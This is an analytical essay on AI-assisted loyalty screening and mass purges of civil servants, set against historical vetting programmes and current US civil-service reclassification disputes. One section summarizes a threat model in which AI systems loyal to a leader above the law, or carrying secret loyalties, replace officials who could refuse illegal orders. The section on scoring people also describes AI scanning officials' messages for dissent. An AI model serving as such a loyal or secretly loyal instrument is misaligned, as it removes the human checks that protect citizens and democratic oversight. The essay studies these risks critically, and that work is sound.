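# AI-assisted loyalty screening and mass purges of civil servants and military officers

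## What a loyalty purge is and what AI could change

A loyalty purge is the removal of many officials for their presumed loyalties rather than for individually proven misconduct. An incumbent, the leader or ruling group that holds executive power, normally orders it. The targets are the civil servants, judges, police and soldiers who carry out that power. Purges vary enormously in violence. *The Decline of Factions* (Li and Manion, 2022) cites more than 1.5 million arrests and more than 800,000 executions in Stalin's Great Purge of 1937–38. In a far milder case, Jair Bolsonaro fired some 3,500 civil servants three days into his presidency of Brazil, according to The Ideas Letter's *Bureaucracy Reconsidered*.

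A government that wants to dismiss disloyal officials first has to identify them. It does this through loyalty screening, which sorts officials or applicants by their presumed attachment to a leader, party or programme. For most of the twentieth century, screening relied on questionnaires, informers and clerks with card files. Much of the same material is now stored on servers, and a language model can go through it in bulk. Whether this makes purges faster, wider or harder to contest depends on which requirements of a purge were ever hard to meet.

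### Purges, vetting and ordinary dismissals

Scholars disagree about what counts as a purge. Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, points out that some reserve the word for cases that end in prison or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. He treats a purge as two decisions. The ruler first decides whether to demote the target or expel the target from every post. If the ruler chooses expulsion, he then decides whether to punish the target further. Under this definition, an official who loses her job but stays free has still been purged.

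Li and Manion define a purge as a "nonroutine removal" directed by a supreme leader or leaders, who invoke some standard that fits the regime's norms. Incumbents seldom admit to purging anyone because invoking such a standard lets them present the removals as a matter of corruption, security or discipline. Li and Manion also distinguish broad purges from coup-proofing, which covers measures that make a military seizure of power harder. A coup-proofing purge removes the few people near the top who could overthrow the ruler, while a broad purge extends to much lower-ranking officials who pose no plausible threat.

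*Mass purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) offers one explanation for why an autocrat would purge officials far down the hierarchy. In its formal model, the autocrat uses purges to motivate and screen a large number of agents. It is clear who will be removed in a mild purge, but no level of performance guarantees safety in a violent one. If the model is right, purges are meant to influence the officials who stay as much as to remove the others.

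Vetting means checking office-holders against set criteria to decide who may serve. OHCHR's *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), a manual from the UN human rights office, ties it to integrity, which the vetting body should judge from each person's own conduct. Lustration is vetting after a change of regime that bars or exposes people who served or informed for the old one. GSDRC's *Justice as Prevention*, like most of the literature, distinguishes purges from vetting on the grounds that a purge targets people for belonging to a group, whatever they did individually. OHCHR objects to such group removals on practical as well as legal grounds. They remove members who did nothing wrong, miss abusers who never joined, and lose expertise while creating a pool of embittered former staff. An incumbent can run a purge and call it vetting, so the label is weak evidence of which one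 is taking place.

On paper, ordinary dismissals differ from purges. In a disciplinary case, a manager accuses someone of a specific act, and that person can answer the evidence. A budget layoff abolishes posts, usually by a rule about function or seniority, regardless of the holders' opinions. Political appointees are expected to leave when the government changes. In practice, the distinction can be unclear, because a layoff can spare the leader's friends and a true corruption charge can be selective. For example, scholars still dispute whether China's anti-corruption campaign, which began in late 2012, mainly removes threats to Xi Jinping, courts public support or checks corruption. In such cases, it helps to know whether colleagues who did the same thing kept their posts and who filled the vacancies.

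### Why officials can check a leader

A leader's order has no effect until somebody carries it out. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give instructions as president and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein (2025) retells this story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* to argue that one president cannot supervise some 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees, who can stall a directive, misread it, quietly resist it or not know what he wants. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks this practical limit has constrained presidents more than the Constitution has.

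Officials can also refuse outright, leak, or testify later. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list what might move an American official to do so: legal protection for those who refuse to break the law, fear of prosecution under the next president, and personal moral or political commitments. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. In autocracies, insiders sometimes remove the ruler. The political scientist Milan Svolik, whose count Li and Manion cite, examined 316 authoritarian rulers who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002. Insiders from the party, government, military or security forces removed 205 of them, while the mass public played a part in only 68 cases.

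Even so, officials can't be relied on to protect democracy. An official who shares the leader's aims, or sees nothing undemocratic in them, has no reason to resist, and many have carried out terrible orders promptly.

Many democracies give officials some independence through a merit civil service. Officials are hired by examination or qualification. A manager who wants to dismiss one has to show cause, such as misconduct or poor work, and the official can appeal to a body the manager does not control. Reformers mainly wanted to stop parties from handing out jobs as rewards, but the same rules let officials say no without losing their salaries. These systems seem to weaken along with democracy. Ibañez and Bello-Gomez studied 85 countries from 1996 to 2022 and found that democratic backsliding is associated with declines in merit-based hiring and impartial administration, though the association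 does not show which causes which (Rutgers SPAA, *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows*).

There is a serious case for giving elected leaders more control over permanent government staff. Voters choose a president or a parliament, but not the staff. America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* argues that because career employees are very hard to fire, they wield federal power without enough democratic accountability. It grants that most of them serve honourably but claims that a significant minority worked against President Trump's policies. The constitutional version of the argument is unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive authority flows through the president, who must be able to control those who exercise it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court relied on the fact that the whole nation elects only the president and vice president.

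Much of this dispute depends on what the officials are resisting. Refusing an illegal order is very different from slow-walking a lawful one, but the same job protection covers both. Just Security's *Bureaucratic Resistance and the Deep State Myth* asks whether bureaucratic resistance subverts the democratic system. The British essay *Could the Civil Service Restrain a Populist, Anti-Democratic Government?* describes scholars who want officials, in some circumstances, to actively protect democracy. An elected leader has a strong claim to direct staff when the orders are lawful, but that claim gives much less support to removing people for opinions that have not affected their work.

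### The seven steps of a purge

A purge of any size involves seven tasks: removing protection, choosing criteria, gathering data, scoring people, dismissing them, resisting challenges and refilling the posts. Incumbents sometimes skip one or combine two. Each task has had its own limit, and AI affects some of those limits much more than others.

Where managers must show cause to dismiss someone, an incumbent planning a purge must first remove that protection by changing the law, declaring an emergency or reclassifying the jobs. Turkey's government used emergency decrees after the failed coup of 2016. In the United States, the category Schedule Policy/Career makes "policy-influencing" career posts at-will, so the employer can dismiss people in them without stating a cause, and they cannot appeal to an independent body. Legislatures, judges and time constraints limit this step, and AI probably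 does little to loosen those limits. A language model could search thousands of job descriptions for posts that fit a new category, which would save staff time but would not give the incumbent legal authority to reclassify them.

The criteria have tended to be crude because clerks had to apply them. A clerk can check party membership or a signature on a petition against a list, but not an attitude. Incumbents could, however, reinterpret the criteria. In the broad purges that Li and Manion describe, leaders read a familiar standard more strictly and apply the new reading to past conduct, so that what went unpunished in the Soviet Union before 1930 counted as treason by 1937. AI could allow vaguer and more personal criteria. Rozenshtein imagines a model, trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts, that checks every memo for alignment with his preferences. Such a model would also make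 it easier to change the standard, since an agency could recheck the whole archive overnight.

Gathering data once required the participation of the target or a neighbour. In the Soviet party reviews of the 1920s, a member gave a short autobiography and then took questions from a commission and the audience. Officials today leave digital traces when they use phones, accounts, banks, official systems and social media. Rozenshtein notes that US federal email is centrally managed and that employees have limited expectations of privacy in their work communications. Most of the change at this step comes from digitisation, which would have happened without AI. AI adds the ability to use messy material such as recordings, scans and chat logs. Agencies that keep their records separate and officials who refuse to hand them over are still obstacles.

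Most of the labour in a loyalty purge used to go into scoring people. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Chinese Communist Party placed at least 4 million members under some form of investigation in a campaign that lasted 18 months. Spending one hour on the file of each of the roughly 3 million US federal employees would take 1,500 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year. A language model removes most of this work, and there is a small precedent for using one. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email in early 2025. It later used AI to assess whether the work that staff reported was critical to their agency's mission. He infers that the same tools could assess loyalty or dissent. They could certainly produce a score, but the score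 might be wrong, and a fast system that is often wrong produces many false positives, people wrongly flagged as disloyal.

In the past, mid-level supervisors could obstruct dismissals. Local party bosses in China controlled their own anti-corruption departments before 2013 and commonly used them to shield clients, until Xi put those departments under Beijing's command. Software could let a central office bypass supervisors altogether by revoking access and issuing dismissal letters from one list. But firing people is already quick once the list and the legal authority exist, and Bolsonaro did it in three days without AI.

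Dismissed people may then challenge their dismissals. A purge's contestability is their practical ability to learn the reasons and evidence, answer them and win a remedy. Courts and appeal boards have constrained incumbents by demanding reasons, but they cannot get those reasons if a dismissal rests on a score that nobody can explain. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI systems might complete an action before a judge can halt it. The people harmed would then have to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether legal AI tools could help citizens enforce their rights. If a single flawed model were behind thousands of dismissals, all the people dismissed could challenge the same flaw.

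Refilling the posts has always been difficult because few people are both loyal and competent. A broad purge opens many vacancies at once, and Li and Manion stress that those who rise during it may keep their influence long after it ends. AI could screen applicants or help inexperienced appointees do the work. It might also do the work itself, leaving no post to fill.

### The hypothesis that leaders will no longer need people

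*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds a general argument on that possibility. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper in April 2025. Everyone who has seized power, or kept it illegally, has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running. Their ability to refuse limited what a leader could attempt. If AI systems become able to do this work, a leader could replace the people who might refuse. The paper singles out three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to an institution's head above the law, secret loyalties built into systems that otherwise look sound, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

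The argument applies to sitting leaders as well as outside plotters. A self-coup is a sudden, illegal power grab by a national leader already in office. Goldsmith (2024) counts 147 of them between 1950 and 2022 and distinguishes them from slower incumbent takeovers. A purge can help with either by removing people who would object. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power.

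An incumbent who fires half a ministry today is left with one that works badly, which deters purges. Capable and obedient AI would reduce that damage and so weaken the deterrent. The incumbent would also have less need to score loyalty accurately, since wrongly dismissing a competent official would do the government little harm.

The argument seems sound if its premises hold, but both are open to doubt. The first is that AI is capable enough. O'Keefe and colleagues, who share the worry, wrote in May 2026 that state-of-the-art AI had yet to fundamentally transform how the US executive branch works. The second is that AI will obey. The same writers expect government AI to obey its principals and keep their secrets "by default", unless the law requires otherwise, and they ask whether designers could make such systems comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress. A companion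 piece, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), proposes that Congress approve advanced AI before the executive uses it in the functions most open to abuse.

Suppliers may object too. In March 2026 a federal judge granted the AI company Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. But Rozenshtein observes that Meta cannot refuse the government the use of Llama, because the model is openly available. People still have to run the data centres and maintain the models. An incumbent's dependence on people might shrink to a few thousand such technicians, and the incumbent would then have strong reasons to screen them.

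If the hypothesis is right, governments that cut staff and adopt AI should keep their services running, and leaders should worry less about whom they employ. Failing services, hurried rehiring and increasingly intensive screening of the remaining staff would all suggest that leaders still depend on people.

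## Vetting by category in Germany, Iraq and Eastern Europe

Governments vetted millions of officials long before people left digital traces. They used printed forms, card indexes and tribunals, and their records show which steps were slow and how often a simple rule picked out the wrong people. The largest programme was denazification, the Allied effort after 1945 to remove Nazis from German public life. The occupiers of Iraq tried something similar in 2003, as did several post-communist governments in Eastern Europe. The United States also screened its civil servants for disloyalty in the early Cold War.

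### Denazification

Allied policy was to remove everyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi. Planners defined "nominal" mainly by the offices people had held and when they had joined the party. According to the Office of Military Government for Germany's *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), the first Allied directive used 1 January 1933 as the dividing line between active and nominal party members. In July 1945 American forces moved it to 1 May 1937. Anyone who had joined between those dates now faced compulsory removal, without any new evidence about what they had done.

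The information came from a questionnaire called the Fragebogen. *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany* (2023), by the historian Mikkel Dack, describes a widely used American version with 131 questions on six pages, covering education, jobs, military service and, above all, membership of Nazi organisations. More than 20 million people filled in at least one version, and the programme took up as much as 90% of denazification budgets. *Denazification Questionnaire (1946)*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that the party's membership registry had survived the war, so staff could check whether someone had lied about joining. But people could also attach their own statements, and they sent in millions of pages. Dack's *Purging Nazism from German Society* (2023) adds that occupation officials lacked the information to verify most of what people wrote, and that many Germans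 used the form to play down or conceal their past.

Until June 1946, military government offices called Special Branches made the decisions. In the American zone they issued 1,521,832 findings. About 16% barred the person outright, and about half recorded no evidence of Nazi activity. A finding was final unless the agency that wanted to employ the person appealed.

The Americans then handed the work to the Germans. Under the Law for Liberation of March 1946, every adult in the zone had to register, and about 13 million did. German tribunals called Spruchkammern sorted the people liable under the law into five categories: major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and persons exonerated. The tribunals' members included former resistance fighters, trade unionists, and professional and lay judges, according to the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin. Offenders faced up to ten years in prison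 under sanctions published by the Allied Control Council (1946). At first, anyone liable could do only ordinary labour until a tribunal ruled in their favour. People could appeal a tribunal's ruling to an appellate court.

Prosecutors had to charge people according to a list of offices and organisations, whatever the evidence showed. The tribunals rejected most of the serious charges. By the end of March 1947 they had dealt with about 59,000 people charged as offenders, upholding the charge against about 4,300 and finding about half to be mere followers. Of 42,942 people whom the American Special Branches had earlier marked for compulsory exclusion, the tribunals ruled 62.5% to be followers and placed about 19% in the three more serious categories.

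These figures probably overstate the error rate of rank-based criteria, though it is hard to say by how much. The Special Branches had judged fitness for a particular post, not guilt. The tribunals were also lenient. Defendants collected character references that Germans called Persilscheine, after a washing powder, because they were supposed to remove brown stains. Victor Sebestyen, in a book passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Rooting Out Nazis in 1946 Germany* (2024), writes that 90% of German lawyers had been party members, which made it hard to find untainted people to run the system.

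The tribunals were slow as well. At the end of March 1947 the zone had about 3.5 million chargeable cases, and the tribunals had been completing 32,173 trials a month. At that pace they would have needed another eight and a half years. They also heard the cases in the wrong order, because minor party members, who were stuck in manual labour, pressed for early hearings, while the worst offenders expected severe penalties and kept quiet.

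The authorities coped by dropping most of the cases. They amnestied the young in August 1946 and the poor and disabled that December, provided they were classed no higher than followers. In 1948 they let prosecutors use a written procedure that relied only on nominal rank or membership as evidence. By August 1949 the law had covered 3,623,112 people in the American zone, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*. The authorities had amnestied 2,504,686 of them, and the tribunals had handled 950,126 cases. Only 2.5% of the people whom the tribunals examined closely were ultimately classed as offenders or major offenders.

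West German amnesty laws of 1949 and 1954 brought hundreds of thousands of former Nazis back into the workforce, and most historians have therefore called denazification a failure. Dack partly disagrees, arguing that the questionnaire permanently disrupted many Nazi careers and helped to discredit Nazism by making millions of people rehearse a life story without it. He may well be right, but these effects don't show that the screening identified the right people.

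### De-Baathification

The American-led Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) used a simpler rule in Iraq. Its Order No. 1 of May 2003 dismissed members of the Baath Party's top four ranks and banned them from public employment, as the Middle East Institute explains. It also removed full party members of any rank from the top three levels of management in ministries, state companies, hospitals and educational institutions. Officials needed to know only a person's party rank and job grade to apply the order.

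The CPA badly misjudged how many people this would affect. Paul Bremer, who ran it, later wrote that American intelligence had put the top four ranks at about 20,000 people. *De-Baathification Statistics* (Cole, 2005) quotes a ceiling of 100,000 from al-Lami, an official of Iraq's de-Baathification commission. He said that 80% of those affected held the lowest of the four ranks and were entitled to return to ordinary posts, and that over 80% were teachers or other education staff. He also said the authorities wanted 5,000 higher-ranking members for crimes. The commission had an interest in making its work look moderate, so these figures deserve some caution.

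The International Center for Transitional Justice's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), which draws on unusual access to the commission's staff and files, treats dismissal by rank instead of behaviour as a basic mistake. The education ministry alone had dismissed 16,149 people by June 2004. The centre's accompanying statement, *Iraq's De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (2013), reports that the CPA ordered many of them reinstated because schools were suffering so much. The CPA had already announced in April 2004 that innocent and competent Baathists could help rebuild the country. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that about 9,000 people whom the original orders would have disqualified later worked in the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the intelligence services.

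Control of the process also became politically valuable. Bremer hand-picked an Iraqi council to oversee de-Baathification, and *The Legacy of Iraq* notes that its head, Ahmed Chalabi, was a returned exile with political ambitions. Iraqis took over the programme in September 2003. A chapter of the same book, *The De-Baathification of post-2003 Iraq: Purging the Past for Political Power*, follows the use of de-Baathification laws through the elections of 2010, 2013 and 2014. A Baathist's old rank never changes, so whoever controls the commission can keep using a rule based on rank. The International Center for Transitional Justice recommends giving such bodies a time limit and keeping them away from electoral politics.

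### Lustration in Eastern Europe

Post-communist governments also wanted to find people who had worked in secret. Party rank was easy to establish, but informers' names were in secret-police files. Czechoslovakia's 1991 lustration law barred former senior communists and people listed in the files as collaborators from important state posts. The interior ministry searched the files and issued each person a certificate. Poland's 1997 law instead required officials to declare whether they had collaborated, and punished those who lied.

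The files were a poor basis for either system. An entry showed that an officer had registered someone, but not that the person had ever informed. Officers with recruitment targets had reason to exaggerate, and they registered "candidates" for recruitment who might know nothing about it. Czechoslovakia's constitutional court struck the candidate category out of the law in 1992. The secret police had also destroyed many files as communism collapsed, so a clean certificate did not prove innocence. Contesting an entry could be nearly impossible. In *Turek v. Slovakia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found against Slovakia after its courts had expected a man to prove that his registration broke secret-police rules, although those rules were secret.

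Monika Nalepa's *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010) examines why some parties waited so long to lustrate. In her account, the dissidents who negotiated the end of communism suspected that the secret police had informers in their own ranks, but did not know how many. Opening the files might have hurt them as much as the communists. Lustration became more attractive when newer parties, with fewer informers to hide, could use it against their rivals. If she is right, the date of a lustration law helps show who expected to gain from it.

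Ukraine's law of October 2014 screened officials mostly by the positions they had held. It followed the protests that ended the presidency of Viktor Yanukovych, whose government many observers considered corrupt and increasingly authoritarian. Officials in a long list of senior posts lost their jobs if they had served for at least a year of his presidency, or for any time during the protests. The law also covered former Communist Party officials from district secretary upwards. Every official had to file a declaration within ten days of the start of screening, and superiors usually carried out the dismissals. Those dismissed in these groups faced a ten-year ban, and the justice ministry published their names online.

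Five of the dismissed civil servants took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on them in *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2019). One was a local agriculture official who had been a district party secretary in 1990–91. Another, the head of a local tax office, had filed his declaration four days late, the day after he left hospital. The court found that Ukraine had violated all five applicants' right to private life. Ukraine had dismissed them without alleging that any of them had personally done anything to undermine democracy. The court also saw no explanation for the law's threshold of one year in office under Yanukovych, and noted an applicant's point that the president who signed the law had served nine months as a minister under him.

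Ukrainian judges had suspended many appeals while they waited for the Constitutional Court to rule on the law. The court still had not ruled in December 2023, ten months before the ten-year bans were due to expire, according to *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2023), a Council of Europe note on how Ukraine had carried out the judgment. Four of the five applicants had their jobs back by then. Parliament had not amended the law, although the Supreme Court had begun to check whether officials had received an individual assessment.

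### Truman's loyalty programme

The American programme examined individuals. President Truman's order of March 1947 (reproduced in Teaching American History's *Executive Order 9835*, 1947) described the loyalty of the overwhelming majority of federal employees as "beyond question", but it covered every employee. As *Truman orders loyalty checks of federal employees* explains, a board in each department used FBI investigations and the attorney general's lists of subversive organisations. The board could dismiss anyone whose loyalty it had "reasonable grounds" to doubt. A central Loyalty Review Board heard appeals.

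Between 1947 and 1956, under Truman and then Eisenhower, the US government screened over five million workers. Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* gives an estimated 2,700 dismissals, or about one for every 1,850 people screened, and 12,000 resignations. Many employees probably resigned to avoid the stigma of fighting a charge, as *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* suggests, so the resignations are weak evidence of disloyalty.

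The charges were very hard to fight because the informants were unnamed. Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee who lost her job, never learned who had accused her. In *Bailey v. Richardson* (1951) the Supreme Court split evenly, which left her dismissal in place.

### Judging people by rank or by conduct

Rank-based criteria are much faster. In March 1947 the German tribunals cleared 697,532 people as not chargeable, largely from their registration forms, but completed only 28,396 trials. Rank is also easy to verify, and people can see whether a public rule covers them. But OHCHR warns that such rules catch harmless members and miss abusers who never joined.

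Judging people individually can correct those errors, but only if the evidence is good and the person can see it. Guilty Germans used Persilscheine to clear themselves, while American employees had to answer accusers whose identities they didn't know. An employee facing a secret accusation may be worse off than one subject to a crude but public rule.

So defensible vetting must differ from a purge in more than its assessment of individuals. Under the Council of Europe's 1996 guidelines, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Polyakh*, an independent commission should make the decisions. It should vet only posts whose holders could endanger human rights or democracy, and any ban should last no more than five years. The person must be able to see the evidence, challenge it and appeal to a court. The European Court of Human Rights allows a legislature to act against a whole group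 without individual assessments, but expects cogent reasons and a narrowly drawn law. A rule that removes the head of a secret police force could pass this test, but one that removes a local agriculture official could not.

The third applicant in *Polyakh* is a harder case. He had been deputy prosecutor of the Chernihiv region since December 2002, more than seven years before Yanukovych took office. Four months after his dismissal, an internal inquiry concluded that prosecutors in the region had persecuted peaceful protesters and that their leaders, including him, had failed to control them. If that was true, a proper vetting commission might well have removed him. The court still ruled in his favour because the finding was vague, nobody independent had reviewed it, and his dismissal was not based on it.

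The ruling seems right even if he was a bad prosecutor, because the law would also have removed him if he had protected the protesters. Ukraine's government made a serious argument that war had left no time for individual assessments. The court answered that an emergency might justify temporary measures followed by a review of each official's role, but not an automatic ten-year ban. Suspending people by category and then reviewing them one by one is probably the best compromise, though in Germany the caseload nearly overwhelmed the reviews.

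### Which delays software could remove

Much of the German delay was clerical. Staff had to translate and authenticate the attachments, look up names in the party registry, sort the forms and write to everyone concerned. In April 1947 alone, officials mailed 2,573,377 notices telling people they were in the clear. The tribunals were short of clerks, transport, materials and even light.

Modern software could do most of this work quickly. The answers also suit computer analysis. Hofstetter, Stuckatz and colleagues have compiled data from over 10,000 Fragebögen in *A Structured Database of the Denazification Questionnaires from the American Occupation Zone* to study why people joined or voted for the Nazi party. In Iraq, the CPA had no reliable personnel database. With one, it could have counted the teachers its order would remove before issuing the order, but AI could not have supplied the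 missing records.

Other delays arose because the tribunals had to judge whether someone had joined out of conviction or to keep a job, whether a character reference was honest, and how much a supervisor should have known. A language model could produce an answer to each of these questions, but it would rely on the same unverifiable statements. It would also help defendants write more convincing statements.

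Faster paperwork would have brought Germany's 3.5 million chargeable cases to the tribunals sooner, but the hearings would have taken just as long. A government with such a backlog can hire more judges, amnesty the minor cases or let the initial sorting stand as the verdict. The authorities in Germany chose amnesties. An incumbent who mainly wanted to remove people would have a strong reason to let the sorting stand.

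## How job protection is removed in the United States

Truman's loyalty boards had to find "reasonable grounds" before dismissing anyone. Donald Trump's administrations have relied more on reducing the number of federal employees who are entitled to a reason for their dismissal.

About 2.3 million people worked for the federal government when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and roughly 4,000 of them were political appointees, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against the administration by Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protects most of the others. An agency can remove them only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and it must give them notice and a chance to respond. They can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a quasi-judicial agency. The act also bans retaliation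 against whistleblowers, which the Office of Special Counsel investigates. But it exempts posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", and much of the dispute since 2020 has been about who holds such a post.

### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

Trump's Executive Order 13957 of October 2020 applied that exemption to career staff and created a category for them, Schedule F. Agencies had about three months to list posts before he left office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agency spending for the president, produced a list, but few other agencies did, according to law professor Nick Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). President Biden revoked the order in 2021. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, adopted a rule letting employees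 appeal to the MSPB if an agency reclassified them against their will.

On his first day back in office, Trump revived the category as Schedule Policy/Career with Executive Order 14171. The order also authorised agencies to remove employees who failed to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". OPM's final rule of February 2026 removed the right to appeal and left the choice of posts to the president. Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that judges can overturn an agency's decision for poor reasoning, as they did in *NTEU v. Horner* after OPM reclassified some posts. Current case law suggests that they can't review the president's decisions in this way.

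Trump named the first positions on 3 June 2026, in Executive Order 14410. Its appendix lists over 4,800 positions, and because several people can hold the same position, the order covers about 8,000 employees. The administration had estimated 50,000. According to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale.

In a dataset Bednar built from the appendix, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce transferred the most positions. OMB, with only 518 employees, transferred 137, while the Department of Agriculture, with over 74,000, transferred 81. Most of the common titles are for managers, supervisors and directors, but the list also includes lawyers, budget analysts, and epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of the positions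 deal with procurement, staffing or budgets and have little obvious connection to policy. Bednar infers that the administration wants more control over the daily work of career employees. If he is right, the order affects well over 8,000 people, because managers who can be fired at will have a reason to cooperate when their superiors want a subordinate disciplined.

The holders of these posts became at-will employees on the day Trump signed the order. In *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Kupor (2026) reminded agencies that they had seven days to tell these employees, and listed a sample termination notice among the new guidance. The employees have lost the rights to notice, to respond and to appeal to the MSPB, as well as the separate procedures for poor performers and the statutory protection against whistleblower retaliation. Agencies must write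 internal policies against such retaliation, but a whistleblower then depends on the agency she is accusing. If a manager used AI to search staff messages for signs of resistance, an employee dismissed because of the search would have no right under the civil service laws to learn the reason.

It is unclear whether agencies have since dismissed any of the 8,000 under the new powers. Bednar thought the administration might hold back on dismissals while lawsuits were pending. Outsiders would also find dismissals hard to count. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported in July that the administration had published too little to establish even the order's scope.

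More transfers seem likely. The order lets agency heads recommend further posts for transfer, according to FindLaw, and by August the State Department was looking for posts to add. An employee there told Heckman (2026) that the effort was "moving relatively fast" (*State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Other agencies had begun advertising vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career, or as planned for that schedule, according to an analysis covered by Wagner (2026) in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*.

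The second attempt took more than 16 months from the first order to the first transfers, largely because OPM had to propose a rule, collect comments and respond to them. AI could have shortened some of that work. It might have mattered more in 2020, because with today's language models, agencies could probably have finished their lists before Biden took office.

Unions and public-interest groups are challenging the category in federal courts in Washington and Maryland. The Government Accountability Project argues that Congress meant the exempting phrase as a term of art for political appointees. It notes that Dwight Eisenhower created a separate schedule in 1953 to keep confidential and policy-determining posts apart from career jobs. The administration replies that Congress gave the president broad power to make "necessary" exceptions to the ordinary civil service rules. Employees who can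 be removed only for cause also arguably have a constitutional property interest in their jobs, which the government may not take away without notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service considers that interest less clear if the orders survive.

Bednar suspects the administration started with supervisors because they best fit the statute. A favourable ruling on them would make it easier to transfer posts with a weaker connection to policy. Most of the cases had been on hold until the president named the first positions. The Government Accountability Project filed its amended complaint three weeks after he did, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists the case as ongoing.

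### The mass departures of 2025

Far more people left the government in other ways. In November 2025 Kupor put departures for the year at about 317,000 and new hires at 68,000. The departures include ordinary retirements and resignations, so the total does not measure how many people the administration pushed out.

Early in 2025, the government offered federal employees "deferred resignation", which meant they would resign and receive pay through September. About 154,000 accepted, by OPM's count that summer. Someone who resigns usually has no dismissal to appeal, so the offer avoided most of the civil service rules. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and two other unions sued, arguing that the offer promised money Congress had not approved and forced people to decide without reliable information. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and standing, and an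 appeals court heard the unions' appeal in July 2026.

The administration also fired probationary workers, who are mostly recent hires and have few appeal rights. OPM directed agencies to dismiss all but the highest performers in "mission critical" work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Agencies fired about 25,000 of these workers, using form letters that cited their performance as the reason.

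Judge William Alsup ruled the firings unlawful in September 2025. He banned the form letter and ordered agencies to correct the workers' personnel files, but not to reinstate the workers. The government has appealed, arguing that OPM acted within its authority, that Alsup lacked jurisdiction and that the workers are "simply out of luck", as Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 28 August 2026 and did not immediately rule.

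Reductions in force, or layoffs that abolish posts, met more resistance. A federal judge blocked thousands of them in May 2025. The Supreme Court later lifted her injunction, but the union AFGE says agencies never carried out most of those layoffs. Agencies tried again during the government shutdown that began in October 2025, and two more injunctions stopped many of the new layoffs. That case ended in September 2026 with a settlement requiring agencies to delete layoffs from their shutdown plans. In the same month, Judge Susan Illston ruled that a plan to cut about half the staff of FEMA, the disaster relief agency, was unlawful. She also sanctioned the government because officials had deleted Signal messages about the cuts. AFGE is a plaintiff in all these cases, so its estimates of jobs saved should be read with some caution.

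Two other changes could weaken protection for people whose posts Trump has not reclassified. An executive order excludes staff at more than 40 departments and agencies from collective bargaining, which threatens the grievance procedures in their union contracts. Courts have restored some of those contracts while the litigation continues. OPM has also issued a Suitability Rule that would let it declare a current employee unsuitable, order the employee's removal and hear the appeal itself in place of the MSPB. Four unions challenged the rule in August 2026. If it survives, it could become a more powerful tool than Schedule Policy/Career, because OPM could use it without showing that someone's job involves policy.

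### Whether Article II overrides the civil service laws

The administration has invoked the Constitution directly in some dismissals. Article II vests the executive power in the president and recognises two kinds of officer. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, need Senate confirmation. Congress can let the president, the courts or a department head appoint inferior officers without it. Other federal workers are employees. The administration argues that Congress can't restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, and that these include some career staff who had always had civil service protection. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) describes hundreds of "Article II firings" at the Justice Department.

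The leading case concerns Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two assistant chief immigration judges whom the department fired without explanation in February 2025. An administrative judge at the MSPB ruled in their favour. In March 2026 the board reversed that ruling, holding that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction, as Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports.

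The Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the board, agreed in June to have all its judges consider the case together, although it cautions in its rules that it will "almost never" grant such a request. The argument is scheduled for 10 December 2026, according to Ricketts (2026) in *Quick Take*.

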